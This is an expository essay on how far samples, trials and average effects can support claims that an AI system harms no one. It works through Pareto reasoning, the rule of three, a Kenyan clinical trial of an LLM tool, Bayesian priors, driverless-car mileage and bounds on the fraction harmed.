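# Verifying claims that AI harms no one from samples and aggregate statistics

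## What a claim that no one is harmed says

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the researchers who evaluate it, often make claims about everyone a system affects. Some claim that each person benefits, others only that no one is harmed. Whether either claim is true depends on what happens to each individual, but the evidence comes from samples of users, averages from experiments, tests before release and counts from monitoring afterwards. Researchers in medicine, statistics and welfare economics faced this mismatch long before AI, and they developed most of the concepts for handling it.

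OpenAI states in its charter that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outdo people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". Its chief executive, Altman (2026), expects in *Our principles* that once everyone has capable AI, people will "massively improve quality-of-life for everyone". Larry Ellison, executive chairman of Oracle, told a conference that AI would make "everyone wealthier", according to The National's *AI will bring in universal income and everyone will get wealthier* (2026). Claims about single products sound more modest. After a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that help from a large language model "was safe".

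These claims differ a good deal in strength, though it is easy to hear them as the same reassurance, and an author can make both stronger and weaker ones within a page. Altman also writes that "most people" could live more meaningful lives, and that AI will be hugely beneficial "on the whole". Both statements could be true while millions of people lose. Even "all of humanity" is ambiguous, since humanity can benefit as a collective without every person benefiting. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), a group of advisers that OpenAI had convened, raised this with the company when it wrote of a world where "all" too often ends up meaning "some".

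### Four claims

The easiest claim to satisfy is that people gain on average, meaning that the average of everyone's gains and losses is above zero. A more demanding claim is that every group gains on average, where the groups might be women and men, or the patients of each clinic. The no-harm claim is that no person in a stated population is worse off because of the system. A fourth claim is that everyone is better off, which is false if the system makes no difference to even one person.

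The no-harm claim does not imply the other claims, because a system that changes nothing for anybody satisfies it and none of them. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement, after Vilfredo Pareto, if no one loses and at least one person gains, which rules out this case. *Pareto principle* (Miller, 1998) illustrates the idea with people who have each received an apple, two peaches and a dozen cherries, and who swap fruit so that some enjoy their share more and nobody enjoys theirs less. The condition is hard to meet in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, it cannot be used to judge most public policies, because most of them hurt some people to the benefit of others.

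The claims can differ widely. Suppose, for example, an AI system changes the monthly incomes of five people, two in a town and three in the countryside.

| Person | Home | Income without the AI | Income with the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Town | $5,000 | $7,500 | +$2,500 |
| Ben | Town | $6,000 | $8,500 | +$2,500 |
| Carla | Countryside | $4,000 | $8,000 | +$4,000 |
| David | Countryside | $4,500 | $8,000 | +$3,500 |
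| Esther | Countryside | $7,000 | $1,000 | −$6,000 |
| Average | | $5,300 | $6,600 | +$1,300 |

Average income rises by about a quarter, and each group gains on average, by $2,500 a head in the town and $500 in the countryside. The system makes four of the five people richer, but Esther loses six-sevenths of her income. The fraction harmed, which is the share of people the system leaves worse off, is one in five.

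The others have gained $12,500 together, so they could compensate Esther with $6,000 and still be $6,500 ahead. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed counting a change as an improvement whenever such a payment is possible, whether or not anyone makes it. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy seems decisive to me here: if the gainers do pay, the change already passes the ordinary Pareto test, and if they don't, the losers are still worse off. Ellison's forecast depends on the gainers actually paying. The National quotes him as calling "the right taxation systems" critical, and he expects governments to fund a universal income by taxing the value that robots add. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations body for work, had argued in May that a government-funded basic income is not the answer to AI's effect on jobs.

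Something like Esther's case has already happened with computers, though less starkly. Autor and Thompson report in *Beyond Job Displacement* that over about forty years, the wages of American accounting clerks rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Over the same period, the wages of inventory clerks fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. Software had taken over the accounting clerks' simpler tasks, leaving skilled work that fewer people could do. It had taken over the inventory clerks' harder tasks, so more people qualified for the job. Autor and Thompson expect AI to divide workers in a similar way, and warn that even if the average effect is positive, "few workers will experience the average".

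Averages are nonetheless the usual evidence for broad benefit. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) restates OpenAI's mission and uses electrification as a precedent, citing growth of about 23 years in average lifespan and about 50% in average income by the end of the twentieth century. It acknowledges that many of electricity's benefits reached people unevenly. These figures fit a claim of average gain, but they cannot establish whether some households ended up poorer than they would have been without electrification.

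### Worse off than what, in what way, and by when

A claim that no one is harmed needs a baseline, the situation against which a person counts as better or worse off. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman concludes that a good baseline holds outside factors constant, as medical researchers do when they compare treated patients with untreated ones. Comparing a person with how they were doing before can mislead. In Immerman's example, a patient has a disease that makes him feel steadily worse, and treatment slows his decline. He is worse off than before even though the treatment helped him, because the before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the disease with the effect of the treatment.

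The wage figures for clerks have this defect. The 13% fall over forty years comes from comparing inventory clerks with their predecessors. Without computers, their wages might have fallen further or risen.

For most purposes, then, the baseline should be what would have happened without the AI. Philosophers dispute whether that is the right standard for harm, and Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, finds it more plausible to compare people with how they were before. A baseline without the AI also has to specify what the person would have done instead. Someone who takes mediocre medical advice from a chatbot may be worse off than if they had seen a doctor but better off than if they had asked nobody. A developer who compares the chatbot with no advice and a critic who compares it with a doctor can therefore disagree about harm even if both have their facts right.

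The kind and size of harm matter just as much. If any loss counts, the no-harm claim is almost certainly false for any widely used system, since among millions of users somebody will have wasted an afternoon on a wrong answer. If only deaths count, the claim may be true but reassure few people. Its truth can also depend on whether we weigh a person's gains against their losses. In another of Immerman's cases, a passer-by pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car, and the pedestrian skins a knee. It is false that nobody was injured in this rescue, but true that nobody was worse off, all things considered.

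The claim needs a time limit because some harms are slow, and because a claim without a limit can go unrefuted indefinitely. Ellison says that universal income is more than a decade away and will come "eventually", so people who are poorer today don't disprove his claim. The claim also needs a stated population, because a tool can be harmless to a clinic's patients and still harm the staff it replaces. Stated in full, the verdict from Kenya concerned consenting patients at 16 clinics of one private network. Agweyu and colleagues followed them for 14 days and compared them with patients whose clinicians used the same record system without the AI.

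### Good prospects and actual losers

A further ambiguity concerns risk. Suppose that 1,000 patients each face a 5% chance of a serious complication under ordinary care, and a 3% chance if their doctor uses an AI tool. Beforehand, or ex ante, every patient has reason to prefer the tool. Afterwards, or ex post, about 30 patients will have had the complication, compared with about 50 under ordinary care. The tool may have caught some illnesses that doctors miss but occasionally recommended a drug that doctors would have known to avoid. In that case, some of the 30 would have avoided the complication under ordinary care, so the tool left them worse off even though it lowered every patient's risk.

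Welfare economists have argued for decades about how to weigh fair prospects against unequal results in such cases, and the question remains unresolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from the economist Peter Diamond, in which a planner can give a benefit to one of two people. Tossing a coin seems fairer than simply choosing, because it gives each person an equal chance, but one of them still gets nothing. A reader may reasonably care more about prospects than results when deciding whether to permit a technology. But the claim that no one is harmed is about results, so it differs from the claim that everyone's odds improve, which is often easier to defend.

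Even that weaker promise depends on how much anyone knows. If the drug endangers only people with a certain gene, a doctor who could test for the gene would not say that every patient's risk is 3%. The tool was a bad bet for carriers from the start. Better information can therefore identify people who are likely to lose from a tool that had looked like a good bet for everyone.

### One outcome seen, the other missing

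The table of five incomes had a luxury that real studies lack: a column with the AI and a column without it, for the same people over the same months. Statisticians call these two results a person's potential outcomes. The difference between them is the individual effect, and the average effect is the mean of the individual effects. In the notation of Caughey, Dafoe and Miratrix (2018), in *Beyond the Sharp Null*, person *i* has the outcome *Yᵢ*(1) with the treatment and *Yᵢ*(0) without it, and the individual effect is

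*τᵢ* = *Yᵢ*(1) − *Yᵢ*(0).

If higher outcomes are better, the claim that no one is harmed means that *τᵢ* ≥ 0 for every person *i*. The claim that everyone is better off means that *τᵢ* > 0 for every person. The claim that people gain on average means only that the mean of the *τᵢ* is above zero, so any number of them can be negative as long as the positive ones outweigh them.

But a person either gets the treatment or doesn't, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes. Caughey and colleagues show this in a table of 16 units, eight treated and eight untreated. Each row has one observed outcome and a question mark for the other, so every individual effect is a question mark too. The treated units do better by 1.13 points on average. Because treatment was assigned at random, that difference is a fair estimate of the average effect, even though no individual effect was observed.

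People often fill in the question marks by judgment. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a sign of a possible heart defect in an infant and credits an AI tool that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Without the tool, Njeri says, the child "would have just gone home". She is probably in the best position to know, but she is still judging what would have happened in a visit that never took place.

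The notation also requires the assumption, stated by Caughey and colleagues, that each person's outcomes depend only on that person's own treatment. If Esther lost her customers to competitors who use the AI, their treatment changed her outcome, even if she never used it herself. Statisticians call this interference. In her case, "without the AI" has to mean an economy in which her competitors don't have it either.

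### Refuting the claim and confirming it

A claim about every person is false if it fails for one. Suppose a system has a million users, and investigators establish that 10,000 of them are unharmed. The claim remains unverified for the other 990,000. Even if the investigators clear 999,999 people, it remains unverified for the last one, while a single confirmed victim at any point would refute it. One victim does not refute a claim about an average, and a random sample of a few thousand people can support such a claim with a calculable margin of error. Good evidence of an average gain can therefore be poor evidence that nobody lost.

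It can be hard to confirm that an AI harmed a particular person, because that person's other potential outcome is missing too. A patient who dies after a doctor follows an AI's advice might have died anyway. Sometimes the cause is clear, as when a patient dies of a drug that no one would otherwise have prescribed. Statistics can also refute a no-harm claim without identifying anyone who was harmed. Caughey and colleagues point out that researchers can reject, with a known risk of error, the hypothesis that a treatment is a Pareto improvement when the results of a randomized experiment would be very improbable if every individual effect were zero or better. Results that fit the hypothesis do not prove it, since they may fit many patterns of hidden harm equally well.

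The available evidence falls short of a no-harm claim in four ways. First, most of the people the claim covers are not in the sample. Second, for those who are, investigators see what happened but have to infer what would have happened without the AI. Third, a study can miss harm to its participants because nobody measured that kind of harm or because it appeared after the follow-up ended. Fourth, some people are on no list from which a researcher could draw a sample, such as an applicant who gave up before an automated system recorded the application, or Esther, who was never a user. A larger sample includes more of the people on the list, but it doesn't show what would have happened to them without the AI, and it still leaves out people who are on no list.

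## What a sample with no observed harm can show

At best, a sample shows that nobody in it was harmed. Suppose for now that investigators can tell with certainty whether the AI left each person they examine worse off. This sets aside the problem of the missing potential outcome, and the only remaining problem is that they haven't examined the people outside the sample.

### The rule of three

The harm rate *p* is the probability that the system harms a person picked at random from the population. Each person picked is unharmed with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* people picked independently are all unharmed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the harm rate is 1%, a sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including no one harmed, so finding no harm in 100 people is poor evidence against that rate. Finding no harm in 500 people is much better evidence, because at that rate it would happen less than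 1% of the time.

The upper confidence bound is the harm rate at which a clean sample becomes improbable enough to discount. At the usual 95% level, that means a probability of 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and the approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 30 people the exact bound is 9.5% and the approximation 10%, and the gap shrinks as the sample grows. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) presented it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated it for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Endoscopic surgery was growing rapidly at the time, and Eypasch and colleagues noted that surgeons were claiming series of operations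 with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon with 60 operations without complications can rule out complication rates above about 5%, but not lower ones.

A sample with no observed harm fits a harm rate of zero and every other rate up to the bound. In a large population, the higher of these rates can mean that many people are harmed. If 3,000 people drawn from a population of a million are all unharmed, 1,000 of the million could still have been harmed.

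### The trial in 16 Kenyan clinics

The rule can be applied to a real trial, after which Agweyu and colleagues called an AI tool safe. The tool, AI Consult, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o inside the medical record system of Penda Health, which operates the clinics. As a clinician typed up a visit, the tool checked the notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the clinician could ignore.

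The researchers randomly assigned 52 of 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma, to receive the tool. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Their main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

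Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and for 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the clinics contributed very different numbers of patients to the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with the AI and 401 without, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 with it and 585 without. Raw totals would be misleading if some clinics see sicker patients. The adjusted interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a difference. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues put the effect between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more.

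The claim of safety rests mainly on the serious adverse events. There were 33 across both groups, 27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. With zero related events among 4,693 patients, the upper confidence bound on the rate is 3/4,693, or about 1 in 1,560. So a tool that caused a hospitalization or death in one of every 2,000 patients could have produced this result.

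Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and that observing no difference is not evidence of equal safety. These warnings are hard to reconcile with the abstract's unqualified statement that the AI's help "was safe". It would be more exact to say that any serious harm the tool caused within 14 days was probably rarer than 1 in 1,560, though even this needs qualifying.

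The tool did sometimes give unsafe advice. A panel of physicians rated 1,000 of its outputs that came with a red alert. They found 918 definitely or mostly safe, 40 neutral, 31 (3.1%) somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 (1.1%) plainly so. Clinicians followed the advice in full in 195 of the 1,000 cases and did not follow it at all in 232. The panel considered their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 716 cases, so the clinicians cannot have been very good at filtering out bad advice. A clinic whose staff trusted the tool more might count a different number of harms from the same software.

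### Shared clinicians and judgments of cause

The rule of three assumes that people are independent, but the 4,693 patients with the AI were not, because they shared 52 clinicians, about 90 patients to each. If harm depends on how a clinician uses the tool, one clinician's patients tend to be safe or at risk together, so the ninetieth patient adds less information than the first.

Statisticians express the loss as a design effect. Dividing the sample size by it gives the equivalent number of independent people. For clusters of *m* people, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 when they planned the trial. The 4,693 patients are then equivalent to about 3,130 independent patients, and the bound rises to about 1 in 1,040, or 960 per million. In this trial, a *ρ* of only 0.006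 is enough to produce a design effect of 1.5.

But the design effect of 1.5 was an assumption about treatment failure. The design effect for harm caused by the AI could be much larger, and nobody can estimate it from a trial that recorded no such harm. In the extreme case, a few clinicians would regularly hurt patients with this tool and the rest never would. The trial would then be in effect a sample of 52 clinicians, and up to 5.6% of all clinicians could be ones who would regularly hurt patients.

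The bound is also much weaker for any single clinic. At Langata only 64 patients saw a clinician with the AI, so observing no harm there is compatible with a harm rate of up to 4.6%, compared with 0.3% at Zimmerman. Adding up the clinics' separate bounds is too pessimistic, because it assumes that all 16 clinics are at their worst plausible rate at once. A harm rate of 3/*n* among *n* patients means three expected victims, so the 16 bounds add up to 48 victims, while the bound for all the patients together allows three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this as pessimism that compounds beyond the intended 5%.

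The count of zero harms also depends on the reviewers' judgment about causes. Fourteen patients in the AI group were hospitalized or died, and the reviewers attributed none of these outcomes to the tool. If they were wrong about one patient, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, or about 1 in 990. If the tool caused all 14 outcomes, the bound rises to about 1 in 210. That is far-fetched, since 17 patients in the control group were hospitalized or died without the AI. But the comparison between the groups is imprecise. The adjusted odds ratio for hospitalization or death was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial cannot exclude a near doubling of the odds.

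Some kinds of harm are also harder to attribute than others. A bad reaction to a drug that the tool recommended is easy to trace. But if a clinician decides not to refer a sick child because the tool shows green, the child's decline looks like the ordinary course of the illness. If reviewers recognize only half of the serious harms that an AI causes, the bound doubles to about 1,280 per million.

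The zero also does not cover the 102 treatment failures in the AI group. For these, the physicians asked whether the problem was related to the patient's original complaint, working from summaries that left out the AI's advice. Leaving out the advice protects their ratings from bias, but it also means that nobody asked whether the advice had caused the failure. The tool may have caused some of the 102 failures while preventing failures in other patients, so we need bounds on the fraction of patients harmed.

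### Finding the only victim

The rule of three treats the population as if it had no end, but a no-harm claim is about a stated and finite population. Suppose it has *N* people, of whom the system has harmed *K*, and investigators examine *n* of them, chosen at random, without examining anyone twice. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* people out of *a*, the probability that they miss every victim is

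C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*) ≈ (1 − *n*/*N*)ᴷ.

With a single victim, this probability is exactly 1 − *n*/*N*, the share of people left unexamined. Investigators therefore have to examine 95% of the population to have a 95% chance of finding that victim. For more victims, setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives a required sample of about *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*K*)). For a population of one million, the required sample sizes are as follows.

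| Victims among 1,000,000 people | People to examine for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950,000 |
| 2 | 776,000 |
| 10 | 259,000 |
| 100 | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 |

Sampling can thus reveal widespread harm with little effort, but it can't realistically rule out an isolated case. A random sample as large as the AI group in Kenya would miss a lone victim among a million people 99.5% of the time. If there were about 640 victims, it would still have a 5% chance of missing them all, which agrees with the rule of three.

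The formula also requires that every person in the population could have been in the sample. Agweyu and colleagues excluded patients who needed emergency stabilization or immediate referral, who lacked the mental capacity to consent, or who could not or would not be contacted afterwards. The bound of 640 per million does not apply to these people, and mistaken advice could easily be more dangerous in an emergency. Investigators who know where harm is likely can do better than plain random sampling by searching there first, but they then need another argument to cover the places they skipped.

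### From a clean sample to a universal claim

A confidence bound does not say how probable it is that nobody was harmed. For that, an analyst needs a prior, which states how plausible each harm rate was before the sample came in, and then updates it by Bayes' theorem. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace used the uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After *n* people without harm, this prior gives the following probability that the whole population of *N*, including those *n*, is free of harm:

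∫(1 − *p*)ᴺ d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. For a sample of 4,693 and a population of a million, the answer is about 0.5%. If the question is only whether the next person will be unharmed, the same reasoning gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession, and the answer is 99.98%. Someone can therefore be nearly certain that the tool will not hurt the next patient, and also nearly certain that it will hurt somebody.

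Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years long and used his rule to calculate odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. The uniform prior leaves out any understanding of why the sun rises, and Laplace added that anyone who had that understanding should be far more confident.

The philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out in 1918 that, under Laplace's approach, the probability that a general law holds in every case stays close to zero until someone has examined a large share of all the cases. If there are infinitely many cases, it stays at zero. Rudolf Carnap's system of inductive logic, published in 1950, had the same consequence, but Carnap suggested that we care mostly about the next instance. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician who worked on the problem with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch, argued instead that the prior was at fault, because scientists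 do come to trust general laws after a limited number of observations, and this seems reasonable. He thought a serious candidate for a law should start with some probability of being exactly true.

Applied to the trial, this changes the answer completely. Put half of the prior on a harm rate of exactly zero and spread the other half uniformly. A rate of zero predicts a clean sample with certainty, while the uniform half gives a clean sample of *n* people a probability of only 1/(*n* + 1). The posterior probability that the rate is exactly zero is then

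1 / (1 + 1/4,694) ≈ 99.98%.

The same 4,693 patients have yielded both 0.5% and 99.98% for nearly the same claim. The result depends on which alternatives to zero the analyst takes seriously; the gap doesn't mean that Bayesian methods can support any conclusion. The uniform part of the prior puts half its weight on harm rates above 50%, which a sample with no observed harm all but rules out. But nobody who let this tool into a clinic thought it might hospitalize half the patients. A more sensible skeptic would say that the rate is either zero or very low, and the sample is much weaker evidence for zero over a very low rate.

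| Highest harm rate considered, if the rate is not zero | Probability of exactly zero before the sample | After 4,693 patients without harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 83% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 51% |

In the last row, the sample changes the skeptic's belief by less than one percentage point. A harm rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean ten victims in a population of a million, but a sample of this size would still show no harm 95% of the time. Finding no harm therefore barely distinguishes that rate from zero.

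Several priors are designed to assume as little as possible, so using one still involves a choice. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that these priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no event has occurred. Jeffreys devised one for unknown proportions that puts more weight near 0 and 100% than the uniform prior does. Replacing the uniform prior with it raises the probability that nobody among the million is harmed from 0.5% to about 7%. The upper bound on the harm rate changes much less, from 640 to about 410 per million, so the choice of prior matters somewhat for claims about a rate but far more for claims that nobody is harmed.

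Winkler and colleagues advise being candid rather than conservative, and building all available information into the prior. In the Kenyan case, this information includes the fact that physicians considered 42 pieces of advice in 1,000 unsafe to some degree. Given that rate, a prior that puts half its weight on a harm rate of exactly zero looks very generous.

### The price of a very low bound

Even if a sample cannot establish that the rate of harm is zero, it may establish that the rate is so low that few people would mind. Under the rule of three, a bound ten times lower requires a sample ten times larger with no observed harm.

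*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven as a benchmark for driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

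When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the 275 million in the RAND calculation. But that figure applies only if no one dies in those miles. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report published in Tucson, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car struck them. The Waymo car may well have done nothing wrong, but this death has to count because the American benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and any further death raises it again. Waymo says that it has not yet driven enough to test fatalities separately.

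Less rare outcomes are easier to test. Waymo reports no crashes with a serious or fatal injury in three cities, but how much this shows depends on the mileage and the human benchmark in each. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without such a crash give an upper bound of 0.045 per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. In Austin, the bound of 0.14 is just below the benchmark of 0.17. In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles give a bound of 0.35, which is above the benchmark of 0.22. Human drivers at that benchmark rate would have had about a 15% chance of no such crashes over the same distance. Outsiders can do this arithmetic only because Waymo publishes its mileage. Other operators of highly automated vehicles release little or none, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), and no national rule in the United States requires them to.

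All such calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, stated this assumption while defending the RAND reasoning in a mailing-list exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo's total combines many versions of its software and hardware, while Agweyu and colleagues tested a single release of GPT-4o. A developer who updates a model every few months has to either start counting again or argue that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one.

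Civil aircraft regulators asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what could show that a program meets such a standard. They considered a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no prior opinion about the program, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). This probability is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so an observer who wants an even chance of a billion further hours without failure must first watch the program run for a billion hours without failing, which takes about 114,000 years.

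Fixing the faults that testing reveals does not get around this. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures early, leaving many that each cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is another long run without failure. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, came to much the same view in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

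Any confidence that testing cannot supply has to come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but will test for only a thousand. This person essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. Such a belief might rest on the same developers' past success with the same methods. But if ten earlier products all met the standard, the rule of succession gives the eleventh an 11/12 probability of meeting it, which leaves about an 8% chance that it falls short. It is also unclear whether the eleventh product is similar enough to the others for the rule to apply.

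A better ground would be a reason to think that the program contains no relevant fault. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that careful design and formal proof provide such a reason. Such evidence raises the "probability of perfection", which corresponds to the weight Jeffreys would place on a failure rate of exactly zero, but does not directly support any particular low rate. That weight could be substantial for a short program with a precise specification, but it is difficult even to specify perfection for a language model that comments on free-text medical notes.

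The 2011 article acknowledges that computers can now run tests on a scale that was out of reach in 1993, and it denies that there is any fixed limit to what testing can show. But as the number of tests grows, the main doubts become whether the tests resemble real use and whether the procedure that marks each result as safe or unsafe can be trusted. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that assessors should treat such doubts formally, because a claim about safety is rarely certain. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system harms fewer than one user in a million, and has no idea of the rate if that belief is mistaken. In the worst case, the chance that the next user comes to harm is slightly over 1%. If the remaining 1% is a doubt about whether the tests can detect the harm, a billion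 more clean tests of the same kind would hardly reduce that chance.

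## Why average effects cannot show that no one was harmed

The calculations so far assumed that investigators could tell whether the AI had left each person they examined worse off. Usually they can't, because they observe only one of the person's two potential outcomes. Randomized experiments avoid this problem by comparing averages. Technology companies run many such experiments as A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a new version of a product while others get the current one.

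Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, imagines a test of versions A and B in which half the users given each version click, buy or renew. If renewal is the good outcome, the average effect of switching from A to B is zero, so the switch looks harmless. It harms no one if every user would have made the same decision under both versions. But if half the users would renew only under A and the other half only under B, the switch harms the first half and helps the second. In both cases, the renewal rate is 50% under each version, so the data cannot distinguish them.

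### Four types of person

When an outcome can only be a success or a failure, there are four possible types of person.

| Type | Without the AI | With the AI | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | Success | Success | *a* |
| Helped | Failure | Success | *b* |
| Harmed | Success | Failure | *h* |
| Never succeeds | Failure | Failure | *n* |

An experiment reveals the success rate without the AI, *m*₀, and the success rate with it, *m*₁. Two types succeed in each case:

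*m*₀ = *a* + *h* and *m*₁ = *a* + *b*.

The four shares also add up to 1, which makes three equations for four unknowns, so different shares can produce the same success rates. For example, we can replace one person who always succeeds and one who never does with one person the AI helps and one it harms. Neither success rate changes, because in both pairs exactly one person succeeds without the AI and exactly one succeeds with it. Repeating this until no one of the first two types is left turns Kallus's harmless story into the harmful one.

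The replacements cannot go on forever, and this limits the fraction harmed. Subtracting one equation from the other gives *h* = *m*₀ − *m*₁ + *b*. Since *b* cannot be negative, *h* is at least *m*₀ − *m*₁, and it cannot be below zero either. In the other direction, everyone harmed would have succeeded without the AI, so *h* is at most *m*₀. Everyone harmed also fails with the AI, so *h* is at most 1 − *m*₁. Together,

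max(0, *m*₀ − *m*₁) ≤ *h* ≤ min(*m*₀, 1 − *m*₁).

Statisticians call these the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. They are sharp, meaning that the success rates alone cannot narrow the range, because each value in it can be produced by some mix of the four types with the same success rates.

Suppose an AI tutor raises the share of students who pass an exam from 40% to 60%. The share harmed could be anywhere from zero to 40%. At the upper end, the 40% who would have passed without the tutor all fail with it, and the 60% who would have failed all pass. When the average effect is favorable, the lower bound is always zero. But the upper bound is zero only if nobody succeeds without the AI or everybody succeeds with it. Otherwise, an average gain of any size is compatible with harm to some people.

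More data would not narrow the range of possible harm in Kallus's example. With a thousand users, sampling error blurs both success rates by a few percentage points, and with a billion it almost disappears, but the fraction harmed could still be anywhere from zero to 50%. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) distinguishes uncertainty, which comes from sampling, from ignorance, which remains even with unlimited data. According to the paper, much of the research on bounds deals with ignorance and neglects uncertainty. Company reports of A/B tests tend to neglect ignorance instead, since a narrow confidence interval around an average effect describes only uncertainty.

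### Bounds for the Kenyan trial

In the Kenyan trial, the raw success rate, meaning the share of patients whose treatment did not fail, was 97.98% without the AI (*m*₀) and 97.83% with it (*m*₁). The fraction harmed, counting only patients whose treatment failed because of the AI, therefore lies between 0.15% and 2.2%.

That means the tool caused between 7 and 102 failures in the AI group. At the lower end it prevented none, and at the upper end it caused all 102 failures and prevented about 95 others. The upper end is hard to believe, because some patients surely return with unresolved symptoms whatever software their clinician uses. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (2026), on AI models that simulate patients, describes such an upper bound as the worst probability compatible with the data, which is not evidence that so much harm occurs.

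The lower bound does not prove harm either. The two raw rates differ by 0.15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.3 points even if the patients were independent, so the true difference could easily be zero or favor the AI. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 does favor the AI. If it reflects the AI's true effect, the AI would lower a failure rate of 2.0% to about 1.6%, and the fraction harmed would be between zero and 1.6%.

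These ranges look narrow only because treatment seldom failed. The tool cannot have caused more failures than occurred. If treatment had failed for 40% of patients in both groups, a trial of the same size would have given a range from zero to 40%. Even 1.6% of a population of a million is 16,000 people. Most of their treatment failures would probably be minor, since an unresolved complaint counts as a failure just as a death does, but a claim that the tool caused no treatment failures has to cover them all.

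### What measured characteristics add

An analyst who knows something about each person can group people by it, calculate the bounds for each group, and then average them, weighting each group by its size. This can narrow the range considerably. Suppose an AI system replaces the human staff of an advice line, and half the callers are experienced with computers. A caller counts as a success if their problem gets solved.

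| Callers | Solved without the AI | Solved with the AI | Fraction harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 90% | 70% | 20% to 30% |
| Experienced | 10% | 30% | 0% to 10% |
| Everyone, ignoring experience | 50% | 50% | 0% to 50% |
| Everyone, averaging the two groups | 50% | 50% | 10% to 20% |

The inexperienced callers' success rate falls by 20 points, so the AI must have harmed at least 20% of them, or 10% of all callers, even though the average effect across all callers is zero. In general, the lower bound on the share of people harmed is the sum of the average losses in the groups that do worse, weighted by group size. Gains in other groups do not reduce this bound, so group results can prove harm even when the overall average does not fall.

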